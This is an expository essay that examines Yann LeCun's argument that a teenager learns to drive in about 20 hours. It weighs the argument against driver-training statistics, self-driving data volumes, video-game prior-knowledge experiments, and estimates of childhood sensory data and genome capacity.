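# LeCun's Argument That a Teenager Learns to Drive in 20 Hours

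## The argument and how LeCun has stated it

Since about 2018, the computer scientist Yann LeCun has used learner drivers to argue that artificial intelligence (AI) still lacks something basic. In *Learning From Observation*, a January 2020 column for the newsletter The Batch, he wrote that many people "learn to drive a car fairly safely in 20 hours of ...", while programs that copy human drivers take hundreds of thousands of hours and programs that learn by trial and error take millions. "Clearly we're missing something big," he wrote. He suggests that the missing piece is a world model, an internal model that predicts what will happen next, including the results of an action. He thinks people begin building theirs in infancy, mostly by watching.

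LeCun built the convolutional neural network, which is still used in phone cameras and driver-assistance systems, in the late 1980s. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's best-known prize, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. He joined Facebook, now Meta, in 2013 and led its AI research. In November 2025 he told Mark Zuckerberg that he was leaving, and he then raised a reported $1 billion for AMI, a company that builds world models, according to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* (2026). He therefore has a business interest in the conclusion of the driving argument, though he had argued for it for years before the company existed.

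### The terms

The argument is about sample efficiency, which is how little data or practice a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. LeCun cares more about this than about the final skill because of how he defines intelligence. *World Models* (LeCun, 2026), the slides for an April lecture at Brown University, defines it as the ability to accomplish new tasks with little or no prior training. By that definition, the skill of a car that drives well only after enormous training is weak evidence of intelligence.

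In his talks, LeCun repeatedly discusses three ways of training a machine. Supervised learning trains a system on examples that people have labelled with the right answer, such as street scenes in which annotators have marked every pedestrian. Imitation learning is a type of supervised learning in which the right answer is whatever a human driver did at that moment. Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error, using a reward signal. The car steers, usually in a simulator, and gets a good or bad score. Self-supervised learning needs no human labels, because the system learns by predicting hidden or future parts of the data. It might watch a few seconds of dashcam video, predict the next few, and correct itself against what the camera recorded.

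LeCun explains why reinforcement and supervised learning need so much data by counting the information in each piece of feedback. In a January 2022 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, he notes that a reinforcement learner receives a single number, and only occasionally. A supervised learner that sorts images into 1,000 categories receives a little under 10 bits per image (the base-2 logarithm of 1,000 is about 9.97). A system that predicts video can check its predictions against the entire clip. This count probably overstates the useful information in video, since much of any clip is detail that no learner could predict or would need. For that reason, LeCun's own design for a world model, the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), predicts abstract representations instead of pixels.

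He gave the most compact definition of a world model in March 2024, in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*. The model takes the state of the world at one moment and a possible action, and returns the state at the next moment:

predicted state at time t+1 = f(state at time t, action at time t)

The state can leave out anything irrelevant to the decision. Applying f repeatedly gives a predicted outcome for a sequence of actions, and a planner can then search for the sequence with the best predicted outcome.

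### The cliff

LeCun's favourite illustration is a car on a clifftop road, with the drop on the right. A driver with a world model imagines turning the wheel to the right, predicts that the car will veer right, leave the road and fall, and rejects the action before moving her hands. She can do this without ever having seen a car go over an edge, as long as she knows that steering turns the car and that things without support fall.

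Now take a reinforcement learner that starts from nothing and has no model. Turning right is simply one of the things it can do, and it has no way of marking that action as bad until the car has gone over and the low score has arrived. Even then one score settles little, since the learner cannot yet tell which of its recent actions caused the disaster. In LeCun's telling it must fall thousands of times to find out that falling is a bad idea, a few thousand more to find out how to avoid it, and millions more to avoid it in every situation it might meet. (Nobody should take these as measurements. They convey an order of magnitude, and he has used others.)

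Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) gives a milder version of the argument. A teenager who has never driven on snow still knows that snow is slippery and that driving aggressively could cause a skid. Here the model helps the driver handle conditions that the 20 hours did not include, which is arguably closer to what makes real driving hard.

Strictly, the cliff example compares a learner that has a model with one that has none. The learner with the model need not be human, since engineers can write knowledge of edges and obstacles into a car's software by hand. LeCun accepts that they do something like this. In his keynote at the computer-vision conference ECCV in September 2026, available in an edited Chinese version in 雷峰网's *Yann LeCun 万字演讲*, he said that cars approaching Level 4 (self-driving within set limits, such as a mapped area) rely on a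 great deal of engineering, including explicit world models. His complaint must therefore be that machines do not *learn* such models for themselves.

### How the wording has changed

LeCun has given different numbers of hours over the years. His chapter in O'Reilly's *Architects of Intelligence*, a 2018 book of interviews, opens by contrasting a human who learns in 15 hours "without crashing into anything" with a reinforcement learner that drives off cliffs 10,000 times. A year later, the abstract of a public lecture, the Simons Foundation's *Could Machines Learn Like Humans?*, gave about 30 hours for learning to drive and to fly planes, with no fatal failures. IEEE.tv's *Self-Supervised Learning & World Models*, a talk for the 2020 robotics conference ICRA, also gives 30 hours, for driving a car or landing an airplane. The airplane may account for the higher figure, because the Batch column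 of January 2020 is about cars alone and gives 20. From 2022 on, 20 is the usual number. It appears in the January interview with Fridman, in Meta AI's summary the next month, and at the start of LeCun's position paper that summer, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. In Seoul in October 2026, he said that any teenager needs only a few hours, according to IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆* (2026), which cites a Korean newspaper.

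The exact number of hours makes little difference to the argument. LeCun's figure for imitation learning starts at 100,000 hours, which is about 6,700 times as long as 15 hours and about 3,300 times as long as 30 hours. He treats the number of hours a teenager needs as common knowledge rather than as a finding about how long learners really take.

Other changes in the wording matter more. "Many people" in 2020 became "most teenagers" by January 2022 and "any 17-year-old" by 2024. The early versions usually specify how well the person drives after learning (fairly safely, no crashes, no fatal failures). Many later ones drop that condition, though it came back in the ECCV keynote. The unit used for the machine has also changed, from falls off a cliff in 2018 to hours of training in 2020, hours of simulated practice and then "millions or billions" of labelled examples in 2022, and billions of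 hours of recorded driving in 2026. The 2020 version is the cleanest comparison because it uses hours on both sides, whereas an hour at the wheel is a different kind of thing from a labelled image or a simulated crash.

The largest change is in what LeCun uses the example to criticize. In 2019 and 2020 he used it against supervised learning and reinforcement learning, and the predecessors of today's chatbots supported his argument. In the Batch column, he praised BERT and similar language models because they learned by filling in missing words, without labels. He expected self-supervised methods to learn from images and video within the year, but two years later he told Fridman that nobody had really succeeded with video.

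By March 2024, LeCun was directing the argument at large language models (LLMs), neural networks trained mainly to predict text. Elon Musk had forecast that AI would probably be smarter than all humans combined by 2029 (VCPost, *Elon Musk Says AI Will 'Probably' be Smarter Than 'All Humans Combined'*, 2024). In a reply printed in Business Today's *Godfather of AI shuts down Elon Musk* (2024), LeCun wrote that if so, AI systems could teach themselves to drive in 20 hours, "like any 17-year-old". But reliable, fully autonomous driving still did not exist, he wrote, despite millions of hours of labelled data, much of which he hinted Musk himself had.

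In the same month he told Fridman that LLMs can pass the bar exam but cannot learn to drive in 20 hours. One page of his slides for a Harvard lecture on March 28, *Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2024), repeats the old complaints about labels and trials and adds a new one, that although self-supervised learning "works great", generating the missing data works only for text and similar material. In London twelve days later, he left out the driving hours and called an LLM "an off-ramp, a distraction, a dead end" on the way to human-level AI, as The Next Web reported in *Meta’s AI chief* (2024).

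In his 2026 talks, LeCun keeps the example and lists more things AI can do. *Yann LeCun Says LLMs Are 'Incredibly' Useful* (Gairola, 2026) reports that at a summit in India in February he called LLMs "incredibly useful" and then brought up the 17-year-old. In the Brown slides, he says that AI writes code, passes the bar exam and wins the International Mathematical Olympiad, then asks where his Level 5 car is. Level 5 is the top grade of driving automation, meaning a car that drives itself anywhere a person could. In November 2026, when Musk announced that superintelligence had arrived, LeCun replied that there were not even fully self-driving cars yet, according to the Telugu news outlet Andhrajyothy (2026).

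The early version compares a person and a program that both learn to drive, and the program needs far more practice. The later version contrasts machines' success at exams with their failure at driving. This is an instance of Moravec's paradox, the observation that what people find easy is often hard for computers and vice versa. But the systems trained on millions of hours of driving data are not the language models that pass exams. The example therefore counts against LLMs only if predicting text cannot produce the kind of knowledge a driver relies on. LeCun does argue this, and he told Fridman in 2024 that language carries too little information about the physical world.

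The answer to Musk also conflates two claims. The first is that no machine learns to drive in 20 hours. The second is that no machine, even with all that data, drives everywhere a person can. A good enough self-driving car would refute the second claim but not the first.

### Premises and conclusion

LeCun mostly delivers the argument as a question with an answer attached. Put together from the various versions, it runs like this:

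- P1: A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours of practice.
- P2: AI systems that have had far more driving data still drive less well, or less generally.
- P3: The difference comes from knowledge the teenager already has.
- P4: That knowledge is a world model, which people learn mostly by observation.
- P5: Current methods do not learn such a model.
- C: Human-level AI needs methods that do.

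P1 and P2 describe a gap, P3 and P4 explain it, and P5 is the claim that current AI lacks something the explanation identifies. LeCun's reason for the "mostly by observation" in P4 is that very young babies can hardly act on the world. He mentioned in the ECCV keynote that some psychologists of motor control disagree and see infants as interacting all the time. He replied that before about three months a baby can do little more than wave its arms, yet it is already learning.

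C is stronger than the premises strictly allow. Even if people learn fast because they have world models, machines might learn fast in some other way. LeCun's definition of intelligence partly addresses this gap. If human-level AI must learn new tasks with little practice, then a system that needs millions of hours for each one does not qualify, however well it drives. The definition leaves open whether a learned world model is the only way to learn that fast. LeCun used to acknowledge the uncertainty. The 2019 lecture abstract calls the idea a hypothesis, and Meta AI's 2022 summary says that world models "may be the key". But the Brown slides advise anyone interested in human-level AI, in capitals, not to work on LLMs.

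The most common objection is that the teenager does not start from zero, since she has 16 years of experience and the machine has none. LeCun raises this objection himself in the 2022 interview. He says many people immediately respond that "humans use their background knowledge to learn faster," and adds that "they're right." He then asks how humans acquired that knowledge. The 2019 abstract already makes a similar point, contrasting machines with people and animals, who pick up vast amounts of general knowledge by watching.

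So the teenager's 16 years are a premise of the argument, P3. Pointing to them does defeat a cruder version, on which comparing 20 hours with millions is enough to show that people have a better way of learning from practice. Critics often meet that version because the 2018 line about cliffs and the answer to Musk both leave out the background knowledge. A reader who knew only those two statements would have good reason to object.

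Anyone objecting to the full version of the argument has to address the prior knowledge itself. "Prior knowledge" covers whatever a learner brings to a task before practising it, whether inherited or learned, and LeCun's P4 concerns only one part of it. When Fridman suggested that teenagers have also spent years watching cars, LeCun agreed but emphasized their knowledge of the basic physics of objects. He said that how a car works is something "you can learn fairly quickly." Someone who thinks that evolution supplied much of the knowledge of physics, or that years in the passenger seat matter more than LeCun allows, can accept P3 and still reject P4.

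## What 20 hours of practice and millions of miles of data measure

Most people take longer to get a licence than the roughly 20 hours given in P1. In Britain, new drivers report an average of 37 to 52 hours with an instructor and another 13 to 20 practising with family or friends, or roughly 50 to 70 hours in all, according to studies collected in the Department for Transport's *Introducing a minimum learning period for learner drivers (category B driving licence)* (2026). The Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency, which runs the test, used to give learners a similar average of 45 hours of lessons plus 22 of practice, which the insurer Collingwood still quotes in its guide *How do I supervise a learner driver?* The agency removed the average from its campaign in 2026 because the government was considering a compulsory minimum, according to the bulletin *Consultation launched on introducing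 a Minimum Learning Period*. The averages are based on what drivers remember, and individuals vary a lot. Britain has no legal minimum, so some people presumably pass after 20 hours.

American figures are harder to use because they show how many hours states require rather than how many learners need. IIHS's *Graduated licensing laws* (2024), a table kept by an insurers' road-safety institute, shows that most states require 40 to 50 hours of supervised driving. Iowa requires 20, Maine requires 70, and Arkansas and Mississippi require none.

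Even if the teenager needs 67 hours, LeCun's 100,000 hours for imitation learning is still about 1,500 times as long. The comparison depends much more on what he means by "drive" than on how many hours the teenager practices.

### What the hours buy

Simons-Morton and Ehsani (2016), in *Learning to Drive Safely*, estimate that people take about 6 hours to learn to steer, stop, keep in lane, reverse and turn, though they had few studies to draw on. By that estimate, 20 hours is more than enough to learn basic control of a car. Nobody knows how long it takes to learn harder skills, such as judging a gap in traffic or predicting what another driver will do.

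One reason is that the parent in the passenger seat does some of the driving, which Simons-Morton and Ehsani call co-driving. Parents point out hazards, tell the learner when to slow down and forbid phone use, so the learner rarely has to make those decisions. NIH's *Teen crash risk highest during first three months after getting driver’s license* (2018) reports that teenagers were eight times as likely to have a crash or near miss in their first three months with a licence, when they could drive without a parent, as in their last three months on a learner's permit. On the permit, their rate had been close to that of adults. The study followed 90 teenagers, according to MedlinePlus Magazine's *Keeping teens safe behind the wheel*, so the exact multiple is uncertain. LeCun's 2018 version, in which the learner never hits anything, therefore describes a teenager and a parent together, and the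 closest machine equivalent is a test car with a safety driver.

Risk then falls fast. Sagberg (1997) sent a questionnaire to about 23,000 young drivers in Norway and found that accident risk halved over the first 9 to 10 months of driving. According to Simons-Morton and Ehsani, improvement is fastest in the first 1,000 miles and six months of driving alone, and continues more slowly for years. At an average of 30 miles an hour, 1,000 miles takes about 33 hours, which is more than the 20 hours in LeCun's argument.

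Even so, young drivers remain much less safe than older ones. In Britain in 2024, about 127 drivers aged 17 to 24 were killed or seriously injured for every billion miles their age group drove, compared with about 25 for those aged 51 to 55, according to the Department for Transport. Lack of skill does not explain all of that fivefold difference. In *Why do drivers become safer over the first three months of driving?*, Day, Thompson and colleagues (2018) followed new drivers through those months and found changes in thrill-seeking and in how they felt about being drivers, as well as in skill. Because some teenagers who can drive safely choose not to, crash rates are an imperfect measure of how much a teenager has learned.

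Other evidence supports LeCun. *Licensing Examination and Crash Outcomes Postlicensure in Young Drivers* reports about 130 crashes in the first year per 1,000 drivers licensed at 16, so at least 870 had none. Simons-Morton and Ehsani describe a study that recorded 42 novices for 18 months. About a third had few or no crashes and near misses, and for them LeCun's "fairly safely" looks about right. Another third started badly but caught up with the safest group after about six months, and the rest did not improve.

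Whether more practice before the test would make young drivers safer is disputed. American evaluations have found no relationship between the number of practice hours a state requires and young drivers' fatal crashes, according to *GDL Supervised Hours*, a summary by NHTSA, the federal road-safety agency. But only 32% of parents in a five-state survey knew how many hours their state required, so these evaluations may be weak evidence about the effect of practice itself.

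Sweden provides a better test. In September 1993 it lowered the age at which people could start practising from 17½ to 16, but kept the licensing age at 18. Nearly half of each age group used the extra time. Accidents per kilometre among new drivers fell by about 15% overall and by about 40% among those who had used the extra time, with no benefit for the rest.

Careful families may have been more eager to start early, which would inflate the 40% figure. Self-selection cannot easily explain the overall fall in accidents, though, because if safer teenagers had only moved into the early group, the remaining group would have looked worse than before and the total would not have changed. A general improvement in road safety could explain part of the fall. On balance, the Swedish result suggests that practice far beyond 20 hours still teaches people something that helps them avoid accidents.

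Twenty hours is therefore more than enough to learn to control the car. Getting a licence typically takes two or three times as long, and becoming as safe as an experienced driver takes months or years of driving alone. P1 is defensible in LeCun's 2020 wording, which includes "fairly safely", but it is wrong if the teenager is meant to represent a competent adult driver.

### Counting a machine's experience

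According to P2, machines have had far more driving data. "Driving data" can refer to very different quantities: the miles a fleet has driven, the hours of recordings used in training, the miles driven in simulation, or the number of trials in reinforcement learning.

The largest figures come from fleet mileage. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, passed 100 million miles with nobody at the wheel in 2025, and by mid-2026 its total was probably around 200 million. Tesla's customers have probably driven about 10 billion miles with the company's software steering while they supervised. Most of these miles were driven by systems that had already been trained, so counting them all as training would overstate how much driving the systems needed to learn.

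Developers train driving models on a selection of their data. NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1 learned from 80,000 hours of curated driving, likely picked from more than a million, according to KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026). Even 80,000 hours is 4,000 times LeCun's 20, so his claim about imitation learning still fits some current systems, though not KE:SAI's own model.

Simulated miles are inexpensive, and a developer can run the same near-collision a thousand times, making the other car slightly faster each time, which no learner driver can do. A reinforcement learning trial is another unit, a single attempt that might last three seconds or an hour, so a count of trials cannot be converted into hours without knowing their length.

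Whether simulated experience should count seems to depend on the purpose of the comparison. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, trained on 40 million games against itself. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, writes that even if it had needed only 100 games with an outside simulator to learn the rules, and could have played the rest "in its head", he would still want to know about the 40 million. That seems right for LeCun's question, which is how a machine's way of learning compares with a person's. An engineer who is short of real driving data could reasonably care only about the equivalent of the 100 games.

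### Machines that learned in minutes

Some machines have learned to drive, in a sense, much faster than any teenager. *Learning to drive a real car in 20 minutes* (Riedmiller, Montemerlo and Dahlkamp, 2007) describes a car that used reinforcement learning to follow a path set by GPS, with no obstacles. Its reward depended on how closely it kept to the path.

*Learning to Drive in a Day* (Kendall, Hawke and colleagues, 2018), which shares its title with KE:SAI's article, describes a harder task. A small electric car had to stay in its lane using one camera, its speed and its steering angle. The network started from random settings. Its reward was forward speed, and each attempt ended when the safety driver took over, so the network was in effect trained to drive as far as possible without intervention.

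The car drove the whole test road without an intervention after 11 attempts, which took 15 minutes including the pauses for computing and for putting the car back in its lane. In this version, a second small network, trained on five episodes of random driving, first compressed each camera image into a short description. A version working from raw pixels took 35 attempts and 37 minutes, and needed one intervention. A car that went straight at constant speed needed 11 interventions, so the task was not trivial.

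This result is hard to reconcile with the cliff story, in which a learner without a world model has to fall thousands of times. Kendall and colleagues used that kind of learner, and it needed only 11 attempts. But they tested the car on the same 250 metres of private lane where it had trained, and an attempt ended if the car went faster than 10 km/h. The car had no destination and no traffic to handle. When another driver wanted to use the road, the researchers cancelled the attempt and restored the network to its earlier state. They had also tuned the learning settings in a simulator beforehand, which the 15-minute figure doesn't include. The experiment refutes the claim that reinforcement learning needs millions of hours to learn even a simple driving task, but it provides little evidence about learning to drive as a licence-holder does.

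KE:SAI's model, released in November 2026, is much closer to real driving. It trains in under a day on one computer with eight NVIDIA H100 chips. It learns only by imitating human drivers and uses only public data. On six driving benchmarks it roughly matched the best published systems trained under the same conditions, and it beat Alpamayo 1 in AlpaSim, a driving simulator.

Training takes less than a day of computing, but the training set holds about 1,800 hours of driving, which is 75 days without a break, or about five years at an hour a day. The chips get through it so quickly because they process many recorded clips at once and faster than real time. A faster computer would shorten the training time, but the model would still learn from the same 1,800 hours of driving.

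The training method also shows why imitation can waste data. In most recordings the car keeps roughly its current speed, so a network can score well by copying that speed, and then brake too late when the car ahead slows. It can also learn to steer towards the points that mark its route, even when one lies off the road. KE:SAI therefore first trains the network to perceive the scene, then adds the car's speed in a second stage, and adds route points last, leaving them out of three-quarters of the examples in that stage. Training in a better order can evidently get more out of the same recordings, which suggests that some of the gap in P2 comes from how people have trained these systems and could shrink without a new kind of AI.

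The result of dividing these quantities by 20 hours depends heavily on which quantity is chosen. The fleet figures are based on an assumed average speed of 30 miles an hour.

| Experience counted | Approximate hours | Compared with 20 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla's supervised fleet, about 10 billion miles | 330 million | 17 million times |
| Waymo's driverless fleet, about 200 million miles | 6.7 million | 330,000 times |
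| Training data for Alpamayo 1 | 80,000 | 4,000 times |
| Training data for KE:SAI's model | 1,800 | 90 times |
| Lane following by Kendall and colleagues | 0.25 | one-eightieth |

No row describes a machine with the same skill as a newly licensed teenager.

### Driverless cars and "we cheat"

P2 also says that machines drive less well, or less generally, than people. The claim that they drive less well has become harder to defend. Waymo carries paying passengers in several American cities with nobody at the wheel. Its researchers compared the first 56.7 million driverless miles, up to January 2025, with human crash rates in the same areas, and reported 85% fewer crashes causing serious injury. The company was evaluating its own system, and the mileage is too small to settle much about deaths, since American drivers average a little over one death per 100 million miles. Still, the difference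 is large, and the comparison was with human drivers in general, who are much safer than 17-year-olds. Within its service areas, Waymo's system very probably drives more safely than the teenager in LeCun's example.

The second half of P2 holds up better. Waymo chooses where its cars operate, and nobody sells a Level 5 car.

LeCun replies that driverless cars do exist, but "we cheat". He probably means the kinds of shortcuts he described in an older interview clip, the AI Podcast's *Yann LeCun on Autonomous Driving*. There he described Waymo running in a small part of Phoenix with wide roads and good weather. The cars carried many lidars, laser scanners that measure distance, which he considered too expensive for ordinary buyers. Engineers had also mapped the whole area in three dimensions, so the car only had to detect what the map lacked, mainly moving objects and construction work.

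Some of these complaints are stronger than others. The small service area is a fair objection to any claim that the car drives as generally as a person, although Waymo has since expanded well beyond Phoenix, to San Francisco among other places. Lidar is just a better sensor, and using it is no more unfair than having unusually sharp eyesight. For sample efficiency, the map and the hand-written engineering matter because Waymo pays engineers to supply knowledge that the car would otherwise have had to learn from more hours of data. Passengers might not care about this, but it makes Waymo's safety record close to useless as a measure of how efficiently the car learns.

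LeCun has taken this line even about Level 5, saying in the interview *Meta's AI guru LeCun* that it was "entirely possible" to get there without common sense, given enough engineering. He also thought that companies such as Wayve, which Kendall co-founded, had been too optimistic about simply feeding data to large networks. His concession about Level 5 makes P2 less important to his position. If engineering could produce a Level 5 car without common sense, the absence of such cars today is weaker evidence that he is right, and his argument has to rest on how much practice a machine needs to reach a given standard.

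Comparing how much practice people and machines need would require holding the skill, the range of conditions and the level of safety the same for both, then counting the hours each needed. The standard might be passing the British test and then driving alone in an unfamiliar town, in rain and after dark, with no more crashes than new drivers have in their first three months. People practise for about 50 to 70 hours before the test, but nobody has an equivalent number for machines. KE:SAI's 1,800 hours is about 27 times the agency's old average of 67, but its model has never been tested this way and uses only a front camera. A Waymo car would probably do well in a city its engineers had mapped, but nobody can express its preparation in hours of practice.

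## Lifetime experience and evolution as sources of prior knowledge

According to P3, the teenager learns to drive quickly because of what she already knows. The usual rebuttal to the driving comparison also starts from this prior knowledge. In *Dissolving the Deep Learning Sample Efficiency Gap*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, Samuel Knoche writes that humans don't learn to drive in 30 hours, because "they are fine-tuned on driving after a roughly two decade-long pretraining run". Pretraining is the first, broad stage of a system's training, and fine-tuning is further training on a particular task, usually with much less data.

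Knoche describes a child who hears the word "zebra" while someone points at a striped, horse-shaped animal. One example is enough because the child already divides the world into animals and other things and only has to attach a label. A leading LLM can often learn an unfamiliar notation from one example too. The same kind of network can therefore look very inefficient when it starts from scratch and quite efficient once it has useful prior knowledge, so a figure for sample efficiency means little without a description of what the learner already knew.

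LeCun granted in 2022 that background knowledge explains the speed. He and Knoche disagree mainly about P5, whether current methods can supply that knowledge.

In Dwarkesh Patel's November 2025 interview *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever granted that childhood and pretraining have some similarities but thought the differences were big. He said that a 15-year-old has had a tiny fraction of an LLM's data and knows much less, yet somehow knows what they do know more deeply.

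### Taking the knowledge away

It would be hard to remove what a teenager learned in childhood before teaching her to drive, but *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) describes a similar experiment with a small platform game. The player has to take a key to a door while avoiding spikes and a hostile pink creature. The researchers told players only to use the arrow keys and finish as quickly as possible. They made versions that removed or reversed familiar cues, and tested each version on a different group of 120 people.

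| Version of the game | Average minutes to finish |
|---|---|
| Ordinary graphics | 1.8 |
| Gravity pulls sideways | about 3 |
| Arrow keys reversed | about 3 |
| Ladders need an odd sequence of keys | 3.6 |
| Plain blocks in place of recognizable objects | 4.3 |
| Textures hide which surfaces hold the player up | 4.7 |
| Misleading pictures, such as coins for enemies | 6.1 |
| Hidden surfaces, and no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 |
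| Plain blocks hidden among decoys | 7.7 |
| All the visual cues about objects hidden | 20 |

In the last version, players moved almost at random and died about 40 times each, compared with about three times in the original. So many gave up that the researchers raised the pay from $1 to $2.25, and the 20-minute average probably understates the difficulty.

To check whether people had slowed down because the strange graphics were harder to see, Dubey and colleagues trained a reinforcement learner on a smaller game with similar changes. Hiding the identity of objects, their location or the usable surfaces did not significantly affect the learner. Removing visual similarity nearly doubled the number of steps it needed, probably because its type of network has a built-in tendency to treat similar-looking things alike. People slowed down mostly because they could no longer use what they knew.

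This is good evidence for P3, but it leaves much of the gap unexplained. In the simplest game, people needed about 3,000 inputs and the reinforcement learner about 4 million, roughly 1,300 times as many. With unfamiliar graphics, people needed 6,500, and the learner's 4 million is still about 600 times that. Prior knowledge must explain some of this remaining gap too, since the players still knew that things fall and that games have goals. The experiment can't separate the effect of that knowledge from the effect of a better way of learning.

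A commenter on Knoche's post points to a 2021 experiment that took the opposite approach. Researchers wrote general ideas about objects, physics, agents and goals into a program by hand, and it learned Atari-style games almost as efficiently as people do. The result fits LeCun's explanation well, although he wants machines to learn such ideas for themselves.

The table gives less support to LeCun's emphasis on physics. Turning gravity sideways slowed players by about a minute, while hiding the objects among decoys slowed them by six. Players could still expect things to fall once they had found out which way, so the gravity test removed only part of their knowledge of physics. They also relied on knowledge that isn't physical. Nearly everyone fetched the key before going to the door in the ordinary version, but only 42 of 120 did so when both were plain blocks. A learner driver has plenty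 of knowledge like this, such as what brake lights mean, or that a child may follow a ball into the road.

### A childhood in hours

LeCun counts 16,000 waking hours in the first four years of life. At that rate, a 16-year-old has been awake for 64,000 hours, 3,200 times as long as the 20 hours of driving practice. His figure works out to 11 hours a day, which is reasonable for a small child but low for a teenager, so the true total is probably closer to 80,000.

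In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (June 2026), Patel replied that a teenager's 16 years of experience do not fully explain the gap. He estimated that Waymo and Tesla have needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data as a teenager gets in those years.

Tesla's fleet supports Patel's range, since its roughly 330 million hours of driving are about 5,000 times the teenager's 64,000 hours. Waymo's 200 million driverless miles support it less well. At 20 miles an hour, which is more realistic for city driving than the 30 assumed earlier, those miles take 10 million hours, about 150 times the teenager's total. But Waymo also trains on billions of simulated miles, according to Knoche, and each billion would add about 780 times the teenager's total. Patel's range is therefore about right for Waymo if simulation counts.

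The training sets described earlier lead to a very different result. Alpamayo 1 trained on 80,000 hours, about as long as the teenager's waking life, and KE:SAI trained on 1,800 hours, about a thirty-sixth of it. These sets are arguably a better measure than fleet miles, because Patel is talking about the data companies needed for training. But neither model has matched a licensed teenager, so his estimate could still be right for that level of skill.

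Less of the teenager's experience is relevant to driving, which also helps Patel's argument. Every hour in Alpamayo's training set is an hour of driving, whereas she has spent most of her life indoors. If only an hour a day has taught her anything useful about roads, she has about 5,800 relevant hours, and Alpamayo has had 14 times as many. Sutskever similarly told Patel he was sure that at five he could already recognize cars well enough to drive, even though he spent most of his time in his parents' house.

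Counting the teenager's whole childhood, not just the 20 hours of driving, divides the ratio of machine to human experience by about 3,200, whatever total is used for the machine. This removes the gap for some systems but leaves a large one for others.

### A childhood in bytes

LeCun prefers to count bytes because he wants to show that children get more data from their eyes than LLMs get from text. He multiplies 2 million optic nerve fibres by the data each carries per second and by 16,000 hours. The result depends on the rate per fibre, which he has changed. In March 2024 he assumed 10 bytes a second, which gave 1.1 × 10^15 bytes by age four, about 50 times the text used to train an LLM. He added that within 300 hours a child has taken in more data than the LLM.

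By September 2025, LeCun (2025) had cut the rate to 1 byte a second, which gives the child 1.1 × 10^14 bytes, and raised his estimate of the LLM's training text to 0.9 × 10^14 bytes. The child now sees roughly a quarter more data than the LLM, down from 50 times as much, and needs about 12,500 hours to overtake it. LeCun still concludes in his slides that the four-year-old has seen more data.

The lower rate is probably more accurate. Knoche reports in an appendix that recordings from guinea pig retinas suggest about 10 bits a second for each human fibre, or a little over 1 byte. He also counts the two eyes as 1.2 eyes' worth of data because they see largely the same things. With both corrections, the four-year-old has received slightly under 0.9 × 10^14 bytes, about the same as the LLM. Patel counts in the tokens an AI system would use and estimates tens to hundreds of billions for all of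 childhood, far fewer than the tens of trillions or more for a leading LLM. Because the result changes with the counting method, an argument that depends on whether the child or the LLM received more data is weak.

Patel's better objection is that people born blind or deaf miss much of this data and are just as intelligent. Gwern similarly notes in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* that their fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, often remains normal. In *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI*, Brodsky quotes LeCun's short answer from a summit in Paris in February 2025: "for blind children, it's touch".

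It is unclear whether touch can carry that much data. Byrnes, writing from memory in the comments on Knoche's post, estimates that vision supplies more than 99% of the brain's sensory data. If he is right, a blind child has received about 10^12 bytes by age four, around an eightieth of the text used to train an LLM. Knoche guesses that hearing, touch, balance and the sense of bodily position might together supply as much data as vision. If so, LeCun's answer works for blind children, though less well for deafblind ones.

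Byrnes's figure seems more likely to be close, given how many fibres the optic nerves have, but neither of them claims much confidence. If it is close, people can become fully intelligent on far less than 10^14 bytes, so the size of the visual stream can't be the reason text is inadequate. LeCun could instead argue that touch and vision both carry a kind of information about the physical world that text lacks. He would have to drop the byte count, but the argument seems stronger without it.

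The objection matters less for driving, because blind people do not drive and a sighted teenager relies on what she has learned by seeing when she drives.

The answer about touch makes the words "mostly by observation" in P4 harder to defend. A blind child learns the shape of a table by running her hands over it, which is acting on the world rather than watching it. LeCun's favourite example of early learning also involves action. In LeCun and Manyika (2026), *Learning Abstractions*, he says that infants work out gravity between about six and ten months, and that eight-month-olds in highchairs will systematically throw their toys on the floor to watch them fall. He rightly calls this an experiment.

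### What evolution could have supplied

Evolution is the other possible source of the teenager's knowledge. Zador (2019), a neuroscientist, argues in *A critique of pure learning* that most animal behaviour comes from the genome and that clever learning algorithms explain much less of it than AI researchers assume. He names LeCun among those who expect unsupervised learning (learning from unlabelled data) to explain how children learn. Zador replies that many animals are capable too soon after birth to have learned this way. A colt walks within hours of birth, and spiders are born ready to hunt. Related species of deer mice dig different burrows, and a pup fostered by another species still digs its own species' kind of burrow.

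Colts and spiders are imperfect evidence about people, who have much longer childhoods. Zador accepts this, and thinks that inheritance and learning usually work together. For instance, monkeys raised without seeing a face prefer faces the first time they see them, but they have to learn which face belongs to whom. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, argued for more innate structure in AI when he debated LeCun at New York University in 2017.

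The main objection is that the genome is too small. It has about 3 billion base pairs, and each takes 2 bits because it can be one of four letters, for a total of 6 billion bits, or about 750 megabytes. (Patel's figure of 3 gigabytes is too high, and the correct one strengthens his argument.) *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi et al., 2024) estimates that a list of the connections in the human cortex would take at least 10^15 bits, about 170,000 times the genome's capacity. By contrast, the genome of a worm with 302 neurons could hold the worm's whole wiring diagram about 2,000 times over.

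The teenager therefore cannot have inherited a finished network, the way a new computer receives a copy of a trained model, but she could have inherited rules for building one. The rule "connect to your four nearest neighbours", for example, is short but specifies a grid of any size. Shuvaev and colleagues, including Zador, tested whether compact rules could also produce a useful network. They trained a small network, their stand-in for a genome, to output the strength of the connection between any two neurons in a larger network, given the neurons' labels.

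The rules were 322 times smaller than the network they generated, and that network recognized 94% of handwritten digits before any training of its own. Full training gives about 98%, and guessing gives 10%. On colour photographs of ten kinds of object, rules 92 times smaller than their network gave 76% accuracy, compared with 89% after full training.

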